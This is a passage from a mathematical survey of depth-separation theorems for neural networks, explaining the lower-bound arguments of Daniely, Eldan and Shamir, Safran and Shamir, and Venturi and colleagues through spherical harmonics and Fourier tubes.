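For example, $P_2(t)=(dt^2-1)/(d-1)$. Every $P_n$ equals 1 at $t=1$ and stays between −1 and 1 on the interval. Legendre polynomials of different degrees are orthogonal under $\mu_d$, meaning that their product averages to zero. The mean square of $P_n$ is $1/N(d,n)$, where

$$N(d,n)=\frac{(2n+d-2)\,(n+d-3)!}{n!\,(d-2)!}.$$

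Multiplying each $P_n$ by $\sqrt{N(d,n)}$ therefore gives an orthonormal basis. The target is a sum of multiples of these basis functions, and the total squared error is the sum of the squared errors in each degree.

$N(d,n)$ is also the number of linearly independent spherical harmonics of degree $n$, which play the role on a sphere that sines and cosines play on a circle. A spherical harmonic of degree $n$ is the restriction to the sphere of a polynomial whose terms all have degree $n$ and whose second derivatives $\partial^2/\partial x_i^2$ sum to zero. For each $n\ge1$, there are two on the circle, $\cos n\theta$ and $\sin n\theta$, and $2n+1$ on the ordinary sphere in three dimensions. For fixed $n$, $N(d,n)$ grows like $d^n/n!$, but it grows much faster when $n$ increases with $d$. For $d=100$ and $n=d^2$, it is about $3\times10^{238}$.

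If $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$ are orthonormal harmonics of degree $n$, then

$$P_n(\langle x,x'\rangle)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i(x)\,Y_i(x').$$

So the degree-$n$ part of any function of the inner product contains all $N$ harmonics in equal amounts.

### How much one neuron can match

A first-layer neuron computes $\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle+\langle w',x'\rangle+b)$. Let $v$ and $v'$ be the unit vectors along $w$ and $w'$. The neuron's output depends only on $t=\langle v,x\rangle$ and $s=\langle v',x'\rangle$, so it can match only the target's average over all pairs $(x,x')$ with the same $t$ and $s$.

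In degree 1 the average is easy to find. The points $x$ with $\langle v,x\rangle=t$ average to $tv$, and the points $x'$ with $\langle v',x'\rangle=s$ average to $sv'$. Since $x$ and $x'$ are independent, $\langle x,x'\rangle$ averages to $ts\langle v,v'\rangle$. The pattern holds in every degree, because averaging a degree-$n$ harmonic over rotations about an axis leaves a multiple of $P_n$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_n(\langle x,x'\rangle)\,\big|\,t,s\big]=P_n(\langle v,v'\rangle)\,P_n(t)\,P_n(s).$$

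The first factor on the right is at most 1 in absolute value. The other two are independent and each has root mean square $1/\sqrt N$, so the product has root mean square at most $1/N$. Before the averaging, $P_n(\langle x,x'\rangle)$ had root mean square $1/\sqrt N$. The correlation between a neuron and the degree-$n$ part of the target is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(d,n)}}.$$

In 100 dimensions this is 0.1 for degree 1, about 0.014 for degree 2, and about $5\times10^{-120}$ for degree $d^2$. The bound holds for any function of $t$ and $s$, so the choice of activation doesn't matter.

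### Theorem 1 and the sine

Let $A$ be the root mean square of the part of the target with degree $n$ or more. Write the network $G$ as a sum of $r$ neurons $g_1,\dots,g_r$, output weights included, and let $\|g_j\|$ be the root mean square of $g_j$. Expanding the square and applying the correlation bound to each neuron gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-F)^2\big]\;\ge\;A^2-\frac{2A}{\sqrt{N(d,n)}}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\|g_j\|.$$

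To bring the squared error down to $A^2/2$, the sizes $\|g_j\|$ must add up to at least $A\sqrt{N(d,n)}/4$.

That is a bound on the total size of the outputs, and a limit on the weights turns it into a bound on the number of neurons. If every weight and bias is at most $B$ in absolute value, the input to a ReLU is at most $(2\sqrt d+1)B$, and its output weight multiplies this by at most $B$. Theorem 1 of the paper, written out for ReLU networks of width $r$, is then

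$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-F)^2\big]\;\ge\;A\left(A-\frac{2r(2\sqrt d+1)B^2+2B}{\sqrt{N(d,n)}}\right)$$

for every $n$, where the extra $2B$ allows for an output bias. (The paper prints Theorem 1 without the square on the left, but the more general result from which it follows has it.)

For the sine, Daniely takes $n=d^2$ and $B=2^d$. To achieve a mean squared error below $1/(50e^2\pi^2)\approx0.00027$, a depth-2 network then needs width $2^{\Omega(d\log d)}$, where the exponent is at least a constant times $d\log d$. At $d=100$, the formula gives about $3\times10^{55}$ neurons.

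### Why the frequency is so high

The function $\sin(\pi d^3t)$ has period $2/d^3$, and the inner product has standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. One standard deviation therefore covers $d^{2.5}/2$ periods, or 50,000 when $d=100$.

This keeps $A$ large. Between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$ the sine has $2d^{2.5}$ half-waves of alternating sign. A polynomial of degree $k$ changes sign at most $k$ times, so it has the wrong sign throughout at least about $d^{2.5}-k$ of them, and on each of these the squared error is at least 1/2 on average. For $d=100$, a polynomial of degree below 10,000 has the wrong sign throughout at least 90,000 of the 200,000 half-waves. The density on this interval is at least about $0.242\sqrt d$, which gives $A^2\ge0.11$. The argument resembles Telgarsky's count of crossings, with low-degree polynomials in place of shallow networks.

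Daniely's constants are much looser. The paper bounds $A^2$ below by about 0.023 and then uses 0.023 as a lower bound on $A$ itself, which is why the error threshold in the example is so small. With $A^2=0.11$, the same argument rules out squared errors below about 0.05. For comparison, a network that always outputs 0 has squared error close to 1/2.

The high frequency also lets the proof use a large $n$, and the bound is exponential only if $n$ is at least proportional to $d$. A slower sine, such as $\sin(\pi\sqrt d\,t)$, has a period comparable to the spread of the inner product, so a polynomial of constant degree can approximate it to any constant accuracy. A depth-2 network of polynomial width can then approximate that polynomial.

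But the argument also works with a frequency lower than $d^3$. With $n=10d$, $\sqrt{N(d,n)}$ grows like $5.3^d$, which is faster than the factor $4^d$ that comes from $B^2$. The target $\sin(20\pi d^{1.5}t)$ is therefore already exponentially hard for networks with weights up to $2^d$. Raising the frequency to $d^3$ increases the exponent in the lower bound from order $d$ to order $d\log d$.

A drawback of Daniely's theorem is that its target has steepness of order $d^3$. Safran and colleagues (2024) therefore list the theorem's accuracy as order $1/d^3$, which is its value after rescaling the target to constant steepness.

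### Removing the limit on weights

Theorem 1 does not rule out a narrow network whose neurons have very large outputs that nearly cancel. But for this distribution, a dimension count that Daniely's paper does not use rules out such networks too.

Fix $x'$ and look at the network as a function of $x$ alone. The term $\langle w',x'\rangle$ now only shifts the bias, so the $j$-th neuron is a ridge function of $x$ along $v_j$, and its degree-$n$ part is a multiple of $P_n(\langle v_j,x\rangle)$. Whatever the weights and whatever $x'$, the degree-$n$ part of the network lies in the space spanned by $r$ fixed functions. The degree-$n$ part of the target is a multiple of $P_n(\langle x',x\rangle)$, which points in a different direction of the $N(d,n)$-dimensional space of harmonics for each $x'$. When $x'$ is uniform, these directions are spread evenly, so a fixed $r$-dimensional subspace captures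 on average at most a fraction $r/N(d,n)$ of their squared length. Adding up the degrees from $n$ upwards gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-F)^2\big]\;\ge\;A^2\left(1-\frac{r}{N(d,n)}\right)$$

for every depth-2 network of width $r$, with no condition on the weights. Even for $d=100$, halving the high-degree error takes more than $10^{238}$ neurons.

Safran leaves open whether a separation of depths 2 and 3 with unrestricted weights can use bounded inputs at polynomial distance from the origin. Stretching Daniely's spheres by a factor of order $d^3$ makes the target's steepness constant while keeping the inputs at polynomial distance, so the dimension count appears to show that it can. Replacing the spheres by thin shells gives the distribution a density, and the count still applies for each pair of lengths. The count doesn't settle the harder version, in which the steepness, the accuracy and the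 radius are all constant.

The bound on the total size of the outputs is also useful for networks of unlimited width. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) measures a network by the sum of its squared weights instead of by its width. It keeps the product of spheres but replaces the sine with a sawtooth that has $3d$ cycles between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$ and is zero elsewhere. Constant accuracy requires an exponentially large sum at depth 2, whatever the width, but a sum of order $d^{5/2}$ is enough at depth 3.

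They also concluded that a learner balancing training error against this sum needs exponentially many examples at depth 2, but on the order of $d^{15}/\varepsilon^2$ at depth 3 for a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$. They assume that the learner finds the best such network and do not analyze how training would find it.

### The depth-3 network

The deeper network computes the inner product first and then its sine. Since $x$ and $x'$ both have length 1,

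$$\langle x,x'\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(x_i+x'_i)^2}{2}-1,$$

so the inner product requires only $d$ squares, each of a single number between −2 and 2. Let $L=\pi d^3$ be the steepness of the sine. The first hidden layer approximates each half-square to within $\varepsilon/(2dL)$, using $16dL/\varepsilon$ neurons. The $d$ errors add up to at most $\varepsilon/(2L)$, and the sine magnifies this to at most $\varepsilon/2$. The second hidden layer approximates the sine itself to within $\varepsilon/2$ and needs far fewer neurons. The total error is at most $\varepsilon$, the width is

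$$\frac{16d^2L}{\varepsilon}=\frac{16\pi d^5}{\varepsilon},$$

and no weight exceeds $2\pi d^3$. This width is polynomial but not small. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is about $5\times10^{12}$.

### Changing the distribution

The depth-3 network is accurate at every pair of points on the two spheres, so changing the distribution on those spheres can invalidate only the lower bound.

Suppose first that $x'$ always equals one vector $c$ while $x$ stays uniform. The target becomes the ridge function $\sin(\pi d^3\langle c,x\rangle)$, which oscillates just as fast as the original, but a depth-2 network of width $2\pi d^3/\varepsilon$ approximates it to uniform error $\varepsilon$.

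Now let $x'$ take $m$ values $c_1,\dots,c_m$, with $\langle c_j,c_k\rangle\le1-\delta$ whenever $j\ne k$. We build a separate ridge network for each $c_j$ and add a penalty that turns it off when $x'$ is one of the other directions. Its neurons are

$$\max\Big(0,\;\gamma_i\langle c_j,x\rangle-\beta_i+M\big(\langle c_j,x'\rangle-1\big)\Big),$$

where $\gamma_i=\pm1$ and $|\beta_i|\le1$ come from the approximation of the sine. If $x'=c_j$, the penalty is zero and the neuron works as before. If $x'=c_k$ for another $k$, the penalty is at most $-M\delta$, while the other terms add up to at most 2. With $M=2/\delta$ the neuron then outputs 0, so only the correct ridge network remains active. The total width is

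$$\frac{2\pi m d^3}{\varepsilon}.$$

A penalty weight of $M=4$ is enough if no two directions have an inner product above 1/2. With up to $m=8d^2$ directions (80,000 when $d=100$), this depth-2 network is no wider than Daniely's depth-3 network.

When the directions are random, width proportional to $m$ is close to the best possible. The functions $P_n(\langle c_j,x\rangle)$ are almost orthogonal for large $n$, and the dimension count shows that a depth-2 network needs about $m/2$ neurons to halve the high-degree error, as long as $m$ is far below $N(d,n)$. The width needed at depth 2 therefore grows in proportion to the number of directions $x'$ can take. Each direction can be replaced by a small cluster, but only if the cluster's radius is well below $1/d^3$, because moving $x'$ by a distance $\eta$ can change the argument of the sine by $\pi d^3\eta$.

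A continuous distribution of $x'$ does not by itself guarantee a depth separation. If $x'$ ranges over the unit vectors in a fixed plane, the target depends on only four numbers, the components of $x$ and $x'$ in that plane. A theorem of Klusowski and Barron then shows that a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate the target. Safran and colleagues (2019) use this theorem for functions of a fixed number of variables.

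Dependence between the two points can also make the target easy to approximate. If $x'=x$, the inner product is always 1 and the target is $\sin(\pi d^3)=0$. If $x'$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $x$, the target is again 0, although each point on its own is still uniform on the sphere. Partial dependence weakens the result much less. If half of all pairs have $x'=x$ and the other half are independent, the lower bound on the error only halves.

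The target is zero at every pair of corners of the Boolean cube when the cube is scaled so that its corners have unit length. Each corner then has coordinates $\pm1/\sqrt d$, so the inner product of two corners is a whole number divided by $d$, and multiplying it by $\pi d^3$ gives a whole multiple of $\pi$. This result depends on the target's particular frequency. For corners in $\{0,1\}^d$, the inner product counts the positions where both vectors have a 1, and $\cos(\pi\langle x,x'\rangle)$ is 1 when the count is even and −1 when it is odd. Daniely cites a proof by Martens and colleagues that this parity function is hard for depth-2 networks when the corners are drawn uniformly, again with an exponential limit on the weights.

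The proof therefore relies on $x'$ being independent of $x$ and uniformly distributed over all directions, as it is on the product of spheres. Independence makes the target a different ridge function of $x$ for each $x'$. Because the directions are uniform, the high-degree parts of these ridge functions fill a space of $N(d,n)$ dimensions, while each neuron contributes only one. The fixed length of the vectors is convenient but not essential, and Bortolotto and colleagues extend Daniely's strategy to Gaussian inputs. A similar argument works for other architectures. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) expands a target in harmonics of pairs of points on the sphere and shows that the rank of an attention head, a component of transformer networks, limits how many of these harmonics the head correlates with, which gives a lower bound on the number of heads.

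### Functions on a single sphere

Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *Depth separation beyond radial functions*, asked which functions $f$ on a single sphere a depth-2 network can approximate, not only functions of an inner product. They split $f$ into parts $f_k$ of degree $k$ and measured how concentrated each part is by the ratio of its largest absolute value to its root mean square. This ratio lies between 1 and $\sqrt{N(d,k)}$.

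A single neuron reaches the upper limit. If it points along $w$, its degree-$k$ part is a multiple of $P_k(\langle w,x\rangle)$, which has tall peaks at $w$ and $-w$ and is small almost everywhere else. Its correlation with $f_k$ is $|f_k(w)|$ divided by the product of $\sqrt{N(d,k)}$ and the root mean square of $f_k$. A neuron can therefore match $f_k$ well only if $f_k$ has a tall peak at $w$.

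Venturi and colleagues turn this into a condition for hardness. Suppose that a share of $f$ at least inverse-polynomial in $d$ lies in degrees where the parts are spread out, with ratios exponentially below $\sqrt{N(d,k)}$. Then no depth-2 networks with width and weights polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ achieve uniform error $\varepsilon$ for all $d$ and $\varepsilon$. The limit on weights matters more here than on the product of spheres, because the dimension count needs a family of functions indexed by $x'$ and the target here is a single function. The condition also does not guarantee that a small depth-3 network exists.

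Symmetry is one way to satisfy this condition. Suppose that $f$ does not change when any coordinate changes sign, and that $f_k$ is largest at a direction whose coordinates are all $\pm1/\sqrt d$. Then $f_k$ is equally large at all $2^d$ such directions. Its total squared size is split among these peaks, so none of them can be very high. For $k\ge16d^2$ the ratio is at most $2\cdot2^{-d/2}\sqrt{N(d,k)}$.

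Daniely's target passes a similar test. Among functions on the product of two spheres with degree $n$ in each point, the largest possible ratio is $N(d,n)$, but the degree-$n$ part of an inner-product function has a ratio of only $\sqrt{N(d,n)}$.

In the other direction, the paper proves that depth-2 networks of polynomial width can approximate even functions whose parts are highly concentrated and shrink fast enough as the degree grows. The proof writes $f$ as a weighted combination of the functions $|\langle w,x\rangle|$ over all directions $w$. If the absolute weights add up to $\gamma$, a 1989 theorem of Bourgain, Lindenstrauss and Milman shows that $m$ of these functions can approximate $f$ with uniform error of order $\gamma/m^{1/3}$. For $P_k(\langle w,x\rangle)$ with $k$ even, which varies only along the direction $w$, $\gamma$ is at most of order $k^2d^{3/4}$, so polynomial width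 is enough even at a degree as high as $d^{10}$.

The condition for easy approximation measures concentration by a different ratio, the root mean square of $f_k$ over its mean absolute value, and it is so strict that $f$ can have no parts above some maximum degree. Many functions meet neither condition. Venturi and colleagues suspect that some of them have depth-2 approximations of polynomial width for every fixed accuracy, but not with a width that is also polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

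## Eldan and Shamir's heavy-tailed distribution and the ball indicators of Safran and Shamir

A radial function depends only on the length of its input, so it is constant on any sphere centered at the origin. It can be hard for depth-2 networks to approximate only if the inputs have many different lengths. Eldan and Shamir proved such hardness, with no limit on the network's weights, for a distribution they chose because it gives the average error a simple form after a Fourier transform. The distribution's heavy tail is a by-product of that choice.

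### A density built from a ball

The Fourier transform splits a function on $\mathbb{R}^d$ into waves. Its value at a frequency vector $\xi$,

$$\hat f(\xi)=\int f(x)\,e^{-2\pi i\langle x,\xi\rangle}\,dx,$$

measures how much $f$ contains of the wave that runs in the direction of $\xi$ with $\|\xi\|$ cycles per unit length. The transform preserves total squared size, so $\int |f|^2=\int|\hat f|^2$. It also turns products into convolutions, which means that the transform of $fg$ is $\hat f$ blurred by $\hat g$.

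Let $B$ be the ball of volume 1 around the origin of frequency space. Its radius $R_d$ is about $0.24\sqrt d$ in high dimensions, and 2.49 when $d=100$. Let $\varphi$ be the Fourier transform of the indicator of $B$, the function equal to 1 inside $B$ and 0 outside. The indicator's squared size is the volume of $B$, so $\int\varphi^2=1$ and $\varphi^2$ is a probability density. Eldan and Shamir take it as the input distribution $\mu$. The mean squared error of a network $N$ is then

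$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(N-f)^2\big]=\int (N\varphi-f\varphi)^2\,dx=\int\big|\widehat{N\varphi}-\widehat{f\varphi}\big|^2\,d\xi.$$

Multiplying a function by $\varphi$ convolves its Fourier transform with the indicator of the ball $B$, which spreads the content at each frequency over all frequencies within $R_d$ of it. The average squared error under $\mu$ is therefore the squared $L_2$ distance between the convolved transforms of the two functions being compared.

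### Each neuron fills one tube

A first-layer neuron varies only along its weight vector, so its Fourier transform is supported on the line through the origin in that direction. The blurring widens this line to a tube of radius $R_d$. The blurred transform of a depth-2 network with $k$ neurons is therefore supported on the union of $k$ such tubes.

On the sphere of radius $2R_d$ in frequency space, a tube covers the points within 30 degrees of its axis. These points make up 13% of the sphere in three dimensions but only about $1.5\times10^{-31}$ of it in 100 dimensions, because almost every direction is then nearly perpendicular to any given axis. The share is even smaller on larger spheres.

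If the target $f$ is radial, its blurred transform is radial too, and spreads evenly over each sphere. Let $H$ be the squared size of the part of it beyond radius $2R_d$, and let $\tau_d$ be the share of the sphere of radius $2R_d$ that one tube covers. The network has nothing outside its tubes, so whatever the target has there counts in full as error:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(N-f)^2\big]\;\ge\;H\,(1-k\tau_d).$$

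Halving this lower bound at $d=100$ takes more than $10^{30}$ neurons. Eldan and Shamir reach the same conclusion by bounding an inner product.

The argument needs no bound on the weights because multiplying a neuron by $10^{100}$ does not move its tube. Combining large neurons that nearly cancel doesn't help the network either, since the Fourier transform of their sum still lies in the same tubes. Each neuron may have its own activation, and the only condition is that activations grow no faster than some power of their input. This gives every neuron a generalised Fourier transform, even if the integral of its square is infinite, as it is for a ReLU. Sigmoids and threshold units also meet the condition.

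### A target made of thin shells

The proof still needs a radial function with a large $H$. The indicator of a thin spherical shell is a good start, since its two sharp edges are close together and produce high frequencies. For a shell of radius $\ell$ and thickness $\delta$, Eldan and Shamir show that frequencies below $2R_d$ account for at most a fraction of about $2\pi^2d\ell\delta$ of the indicator's squared size. When $\ell$ is of order $\sqrt d$, a thickness of order $d^{-3/2}$ is enough to put half of the squared size above $2R_d$. Wherever $\varphi$ is not close to zero, it hardly varies across such a thin shell, so multiplying by $\varphi$ mostly rescales the indicator.

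One shell this thin holds only about $1/d^2$ of the probability, up to a constant, which is too little for a constant error. The target therefore uses on the order of $d^2$ adjacent shells, which fill the range of lengths from $\alpha\sqrt d$ to $2\alpha\sqrt d$ for a large constant $\alpha$. A function equal to 1 on all of them would amount to one thick shell, with mostly low frequencies. Eldan and Shamir avoid this by giving each shell its own sign:

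$$\tilde g(x)=\sum_i\epsilon_i\,\mathbf 1\big(\|x\|\in\Delta_i\big),\qquad \epsilon_i=\pm1,$$

where the $\Delta_i$ are the short intervals of length and the sum skips those on which $\varphi$ comes close to zero. If the signs are random, the cross terms between shells average to zero, and the expected high-frequency part of the sum is as large as the parts of the separate shells added together. At least one choice of signs does as well as the average. The proof does not identify it.

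Along any ray from the origin, this target jumps irregularly among −1, 0 and 1, on the order of $d^2$ times. The output of a depth-3 network cannot jump, so the network computes $g$, a version of the target with steep ramps in place of the jumps. Its first hidden layer approximates $\min(x_i^2,R^2)$ for each coordinate, with $R=2\alpha\sqrt d$, and its second computes $g$ from the sum of these values. The cap at $R^2$ makes the construction work for inputs of arbitrarily large norm, because once a single coordinate exceeds $R$ in absolute value, the sum is at least $R^2$ and the target is 0.

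This construction gives the theorem's width of order $d^{19/4}$, or about $3\times10^9$ at $d=100$, ignoring constants. The theorem's lower bound $c$ on the squared error of narrow depth-2 networks is small because the target is nonzero on at most about a fraction $0.1/\alpha$ of the inputs, so a network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of at most about $0.1/\alpha$.

### How long the inputs are

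The direction of a random input is uniform, and its length $r$ has density

$$p(r)=\frac dr\,J_{d/2}(2\pi R_dr)^2.$$

Here $J_{d/2}$ is a Bessel function. It stays close to zero until its argument reaches about $d/2$, and then oscillates with waves whose height shrinks like $1/\sqrt r$. The lengths therefore start at about $0.33\sqrt d$, and from there $p(r)$ falls only like $1/r^2$. For large $R$,

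$$\Pr(\|x\|>R)\approx\frac{0.21\sqrt d}{R}.$$

Eldan and Shamir's own estimates give an upper bound of $1.3\sqrt d/R$ for $R\ge\sqrt d$.

In 100 dimensions, half of all inputs drawn from $\mu$ have length below about 4.5 and fewer than 1% are shorter than 3, but 2% are longer than 100 and 0.2% are longer than 1,000. By comparison, a standard Gaussian vector in 100 dimensions has length between 8.6 and 11.4 about 95% of the time. The mean length under $\mu$ is infinite, because lengths between $R$ and $2R$ contribute about $0.15\sqrt d$ to it however large $R$ is.

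A single ReLU neuron has infinite mean squared error under this distribution, and so does any ReLU network whose output keeps growing over a set of directions with positive probability. The lower bound is trivial for these networks, but not for ReLU networks that level off or networks with bounded activations such as the sigmoid.

The tail also complicates training. In *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023) used a rescaled version of the distribution and had to clip the gradients because they are otherwise undefined. They note that the heavy tail is there mostly for the lower bound.

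### Why cutting off the tail does not work

Real inputs are bounded, so it is natural to discard everything beyond some large radius $R$ and hope that the theorem survives. The error under $\mu$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(N-g)^2\big]=\Pr(\|x\|\le R)\;\mathbb{E}\big[(N-g)^2\,\big|\,\|x\|\le R\big]+\int_{\|x\|>R}(N-g)^2\,\varphi^2\,dx.$$

The theorem bounds only the total error, and Safran objects to truncation because the second term may account for all of that error. A narrow ReLU network that matched $g$ up to length $R$ and kept rising beyond $R$ would have infinite total error but zero error under the truncated distribution. The theorem does not rule out such a network, though nobody has found one.

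For sigmoid networks, bounding the output weights repairs the argument, but the required radius grows with the bound. If the absolute output weights add up to at most $V$, then $|N-g|\le V+2$ everywhere, and the tail contributes at most $1.3\,(V+2)^2\sqrt d/R$ to the error. This is below $c/2$ once $R$ exceeds $2.6\,(V+2)^2\sqrt d/c$, so the rest of the error must come from inputs within radius $R$. If the weights are exponentially large, this radius is exponential too. For ReLU networks, the same estimate fails even with a weight bound, because any linear growth in the network's output makes the tail's contribution infinite.

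The method requires unbounded inputs. The tubes have a finite radius because the Fourier transform of $\varphi$ vanishes outside a ball. A nonzero function and its Fourier transform cannot both vanish outside bounded regions, so $\varphi$ must have unbounded support. Separations for bounded inputs need other arguments, such as spherical harmonics or the exponentially distant cubes that Safran uses to avoid a weight bound.

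### Indicators of balls and ellipsoids

Safran and Shamir derived their theorem on ball indicators from this result. A ball's indicator jumps once along each ray and does not oscillate.

Their proof takes the shells apart. The indicator of the shell between radii $a$ and $b$ is the indicator of the larger ball minus that of the smaller one, so the target $\tilde g$, with $n$ shells, is a signed sum of $2n$ ball indicators. Suppose that a depth-2 network of width $m$ could approximate each of these balls under $\mu$ with mean squared error $\varepsilon$. Adding the $2n$ networks with the right signs gives a depth-2 network of width $2nm$ for $\tilde g$. The root-mean-square errors add up to at most $2n\sqrt\varepsilon$. But Eldan and Shamir's theorem puts this error above some constant $\delta$ unless the width is exponential, so

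$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\delta^2}{4n^2},$$

which is of order $1/d^4$ because $n$ is of order $d^2$. At least one of the balls must then be hard to approximate to this accuracy. The threshold shrinks with $d$ because the proof has to allow for $2n$ errors that all reinforce one another. If the errors were uncorrelated, their squares would add instead, and the threshold would be of order $1/d^2$.

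Rescaling the inputs turns a ball of one radius into a ball of another, and a depth-2 network can account for the rescaling in its first-layer weights. The indicator of a ball of any given radius is therefore hard for depth-2 networks to approximate under some rescaled copy of $\mu$, although the proof does not determine the scale. Applying an invertible linear map and a shift extends the result to every ellipsoid.

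Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, instead fix one heavy-tailed distribution in each dimension first, then prove that a ball with some radius between 1 and 2 is hard under it, again for squared errors below order $1/d^4$. Their second theorem is for bounded inputs, where achieving a squared error of order $1/m^2$ requires either a width or a weight norm exponential in the smaller of $d$ and $m$. Taking $m=d$ raises the threshold to order $1/d^2$, but unlike the first, this theorem does not rule out narrow networks with very large weights.

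For many bounded distributions, no version of the theorem could rule out a constant error. Replacing the jump at $\|x\|=1$ with a ramp of width $\eta$ changes the function only where the input's length is between 1 and $1+\eta$. If the inputs stay within a fixed radius and their length has a density that does not grow with $d$, a small constant $\eta$ adds little error. The ramp has constant steepness $1/\eta$, so the theorem of Safran and colleagues (2019) on radial functions gives a depth-2 network of polynomial width that approximates it. The inputs in Safran and Shamir's training experiment, with a uniform direction and a length uniform on $[0,2]$, meet these conditions.

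Safran and Shamir's depth-3 network approximates $\|x\|^2$ to within $\delta$ in the first hidden layer and applies a steep threshold in the second. Its width is of order $d^2/\delta$. Errors occur only near the ball's surface, so the squared error is of order $\delta$ unless the distribution concentrates inputs near that surface.

Safran and colleagues (2019) apply the same reduction to the cone $\max(0,1-\|x\|)$, which has steepness 1 and no jump. Two cones of slightly different size give a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 between $z$ and $z+\eta$:

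$$\frac{\max(0,z+\eta-\|x\|)-\max(0,z-\|x\|)}{\eta}.$$

Dividing by the small number $\eta$ magnifies the error in approximating each cone, so the threshold becomes stricter. Under a rescaled copy of $\mu$, their theorem rules out only root-mean-square errors below order $1/d^6$.

### Functions of the 1-norm, and smooth functions

Safran and Shamir have two further results that do not depend on Eldan and Shamir's distribution. One concerns functions of $\|x\|_1=\sum_i|x_i|$, such as $\max(0,\|x\|_1-1)$. A depth-3 ReLU network of width $2d$ computes this function exactly, using two neurons for each $|x_i|$ and one for the outer maximum.

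A depth-2 ReLU network is linear except on the hyperplanes where its neurons switch on or off. To reproduce the bend at $\|x\|_1=1$, it needs such a hyperplane close to most points of that surface, which has $2^d$ flat faces in $d$ dimensions. The points within $\varepsilon$ of any one hyperplane cover only a small part of the surface. Safran and Shamir use this to prove that, under a distribution on a slightly larger 1-norm ball, a squared error below order $\varepsilon^2$ requires at least about $1/\varepsilon$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The bound grows this way until $1/\varepsilon$ becomes exponential in $d$.

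This bound is only polynomial in the accuracy, but they conjectured that it could be much improved. In 2016 they knew of no depth-2 network with fewer than about $2^d$ neurons that approximates the function to better than constant accuracy.

The other result uses the uniform distribution on the solid cube $[0,1]^d$ and is closer to Telgarsky's argument. The targets are smooth functions with some curvature, of which $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ is the simplest. On an interval of length $h$, the best linear fit to $x^2$ has a mean squared error of $h^4/180$. A function with $p$ linear pieces therefore has an error of at least

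$$\frac{1}{180\,p^4}.$$

A ReLU network of depth $k$ and width $m$ has at most $(2m)^k$ linear pieces along a line, so its error in approximating a curved function is at least of order $(2m)^{-4k}$. Safran and Shamir prove a bound of this form for every twice-differentiable function whose curvature in some fixed direction is at least a positive constant over a connected region that fills a constant fraction of the cube.

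A depth-2 network has at most $m+1$ pieces, and reducing the squared error for $x^2$ to $10^{-12}$ takes at least 272 neurons. The gap between shallow and deep networks is exponential only in the number of accurate digits. A network whose depth grows with the required accuracy can use Telgarsky's triangle map to extract the binary digits of its input and then do something like long multiplication. It computes the product of two bounded numbers to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere, with width and depth both of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

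Like the sawtooth, this target remains hard under any distribution that gives $x_1$ a density bounded away from zero on some interval, however the other coordinates are distributed. It is trivial on the Boolean cube $\{0,1\}^d$ because $x_1^2=x_1$ there.

| Target of Safran and Shamir | Input distribution | Squared error | Shallow width needed | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| indicator of a ball or ellipsoid | transformed copy of Eldan and Shamir's | below order $1/d^4$ | exponential in $d$ (depth 2) | depth 3, width of order $d^2/\delta$ for squared error $\delta$ (unit ball) |
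| $\max(0,\Vert x\Vert_1-1)$ | built for the proof, bounded | below order $\varepsilon^2$ | about $1/\varepsilon$, up to exponential in $d$ (depth 2) | depth 3, width $2d$, exact |
| $x^2$ and other curved functions | uniform on the solid cube | below $\varepsilon$ | polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ (any fixed depth) | width and depth polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

### Targets that are not radial

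The tube argument needs a transform that spreads over very many directions, and radial symmetry is only one way to get this. Venturi and colleagues get it from a layer of ReLUs. Their main example is

$$f(x)=\exp\Big(2\pi i\,d^2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\max(0,x_k)\Big).$$

The values are complex, with a cosine as the real part and a sine as the imaginary part. The squared errors of the two parts add up to the total squared error, so at least one part is hard for ordinary real networks to approximate.

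In the region where the coordinates in some set $S$ are positive and the others are negative, $f$ is a single wave whose frequency vector has the entry $d^2$ in the positions of $S$ and 0 elsewhere. One neuron with a suitable activation can match this wave exactly, but the region has probability only $2^{-d}$. There are $2^d$ such regions, and their waves all run in different directions, except that $f$ is constant in the region where every coordinate is negative.

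The input distribution gives each coordinate, independently, the density

$$\frac32\left(\frac{\sin\pi t}{\pi t}\right)^4.$$

This is again the square of a Fourier transform, but the transform of a triangular bump on $[-1,1]$ instead of a ball's indicator. A network with $k$ neurons has mean squared error at least

$$1-1300\,k\,d^2\,(0.75)^d.$$

A depth-2 network needs about 180,000 neurons to get an error below 1/4 at $d=100$, and about $10^{17}$ at $d=200$. The zero function has squared error 1, so in high dimensions a narrow depth-2 network can hardly improve on it. This is a much stronger result than Eldan and Shamir's theorem, which only shows that the error is at least a small constant. A network with two hidden layers and standard activations needs on the order of $d^6/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ neurons to reach squared error $\varepsilon$.

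The tails are also much lighter here. A triangular bump has no jump at its edge, so its transform decays faster than that of a ball's indicator. The chance that a coordinate exceeds $t$ in absolute value falls like $1/t^3$, and each coordinate has a finite variance of about 0.076. The tube argument therefore does not require an infinite mean length, although it still requires unbounded inputs.

Their general theorem covers functions of the form $\exp\big(2\pi i\,r(\langle v,x\rangle+\langle w,x_+\rangle)\big)$, where $x_+$ is $x$ with its negative coordinates set to 0. Under the density above, $r|w_j|$ must be at least of order $d^2$ for more than about 79% of the coordinates.

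Conversely, Venturi and colleagues also prove that depth-2 networks can efficiently approximate some depth-3 networks. Suppose the input norm, the steepness of the activations, and the sum of the absolute weights of each neuron in the depth-3 network are all bounded by constants. Then, for any fixed uniform error, a depth-2 network can approximate the depth-3 network with width polynomial in the width of the depth-3 network's first hidden layer.

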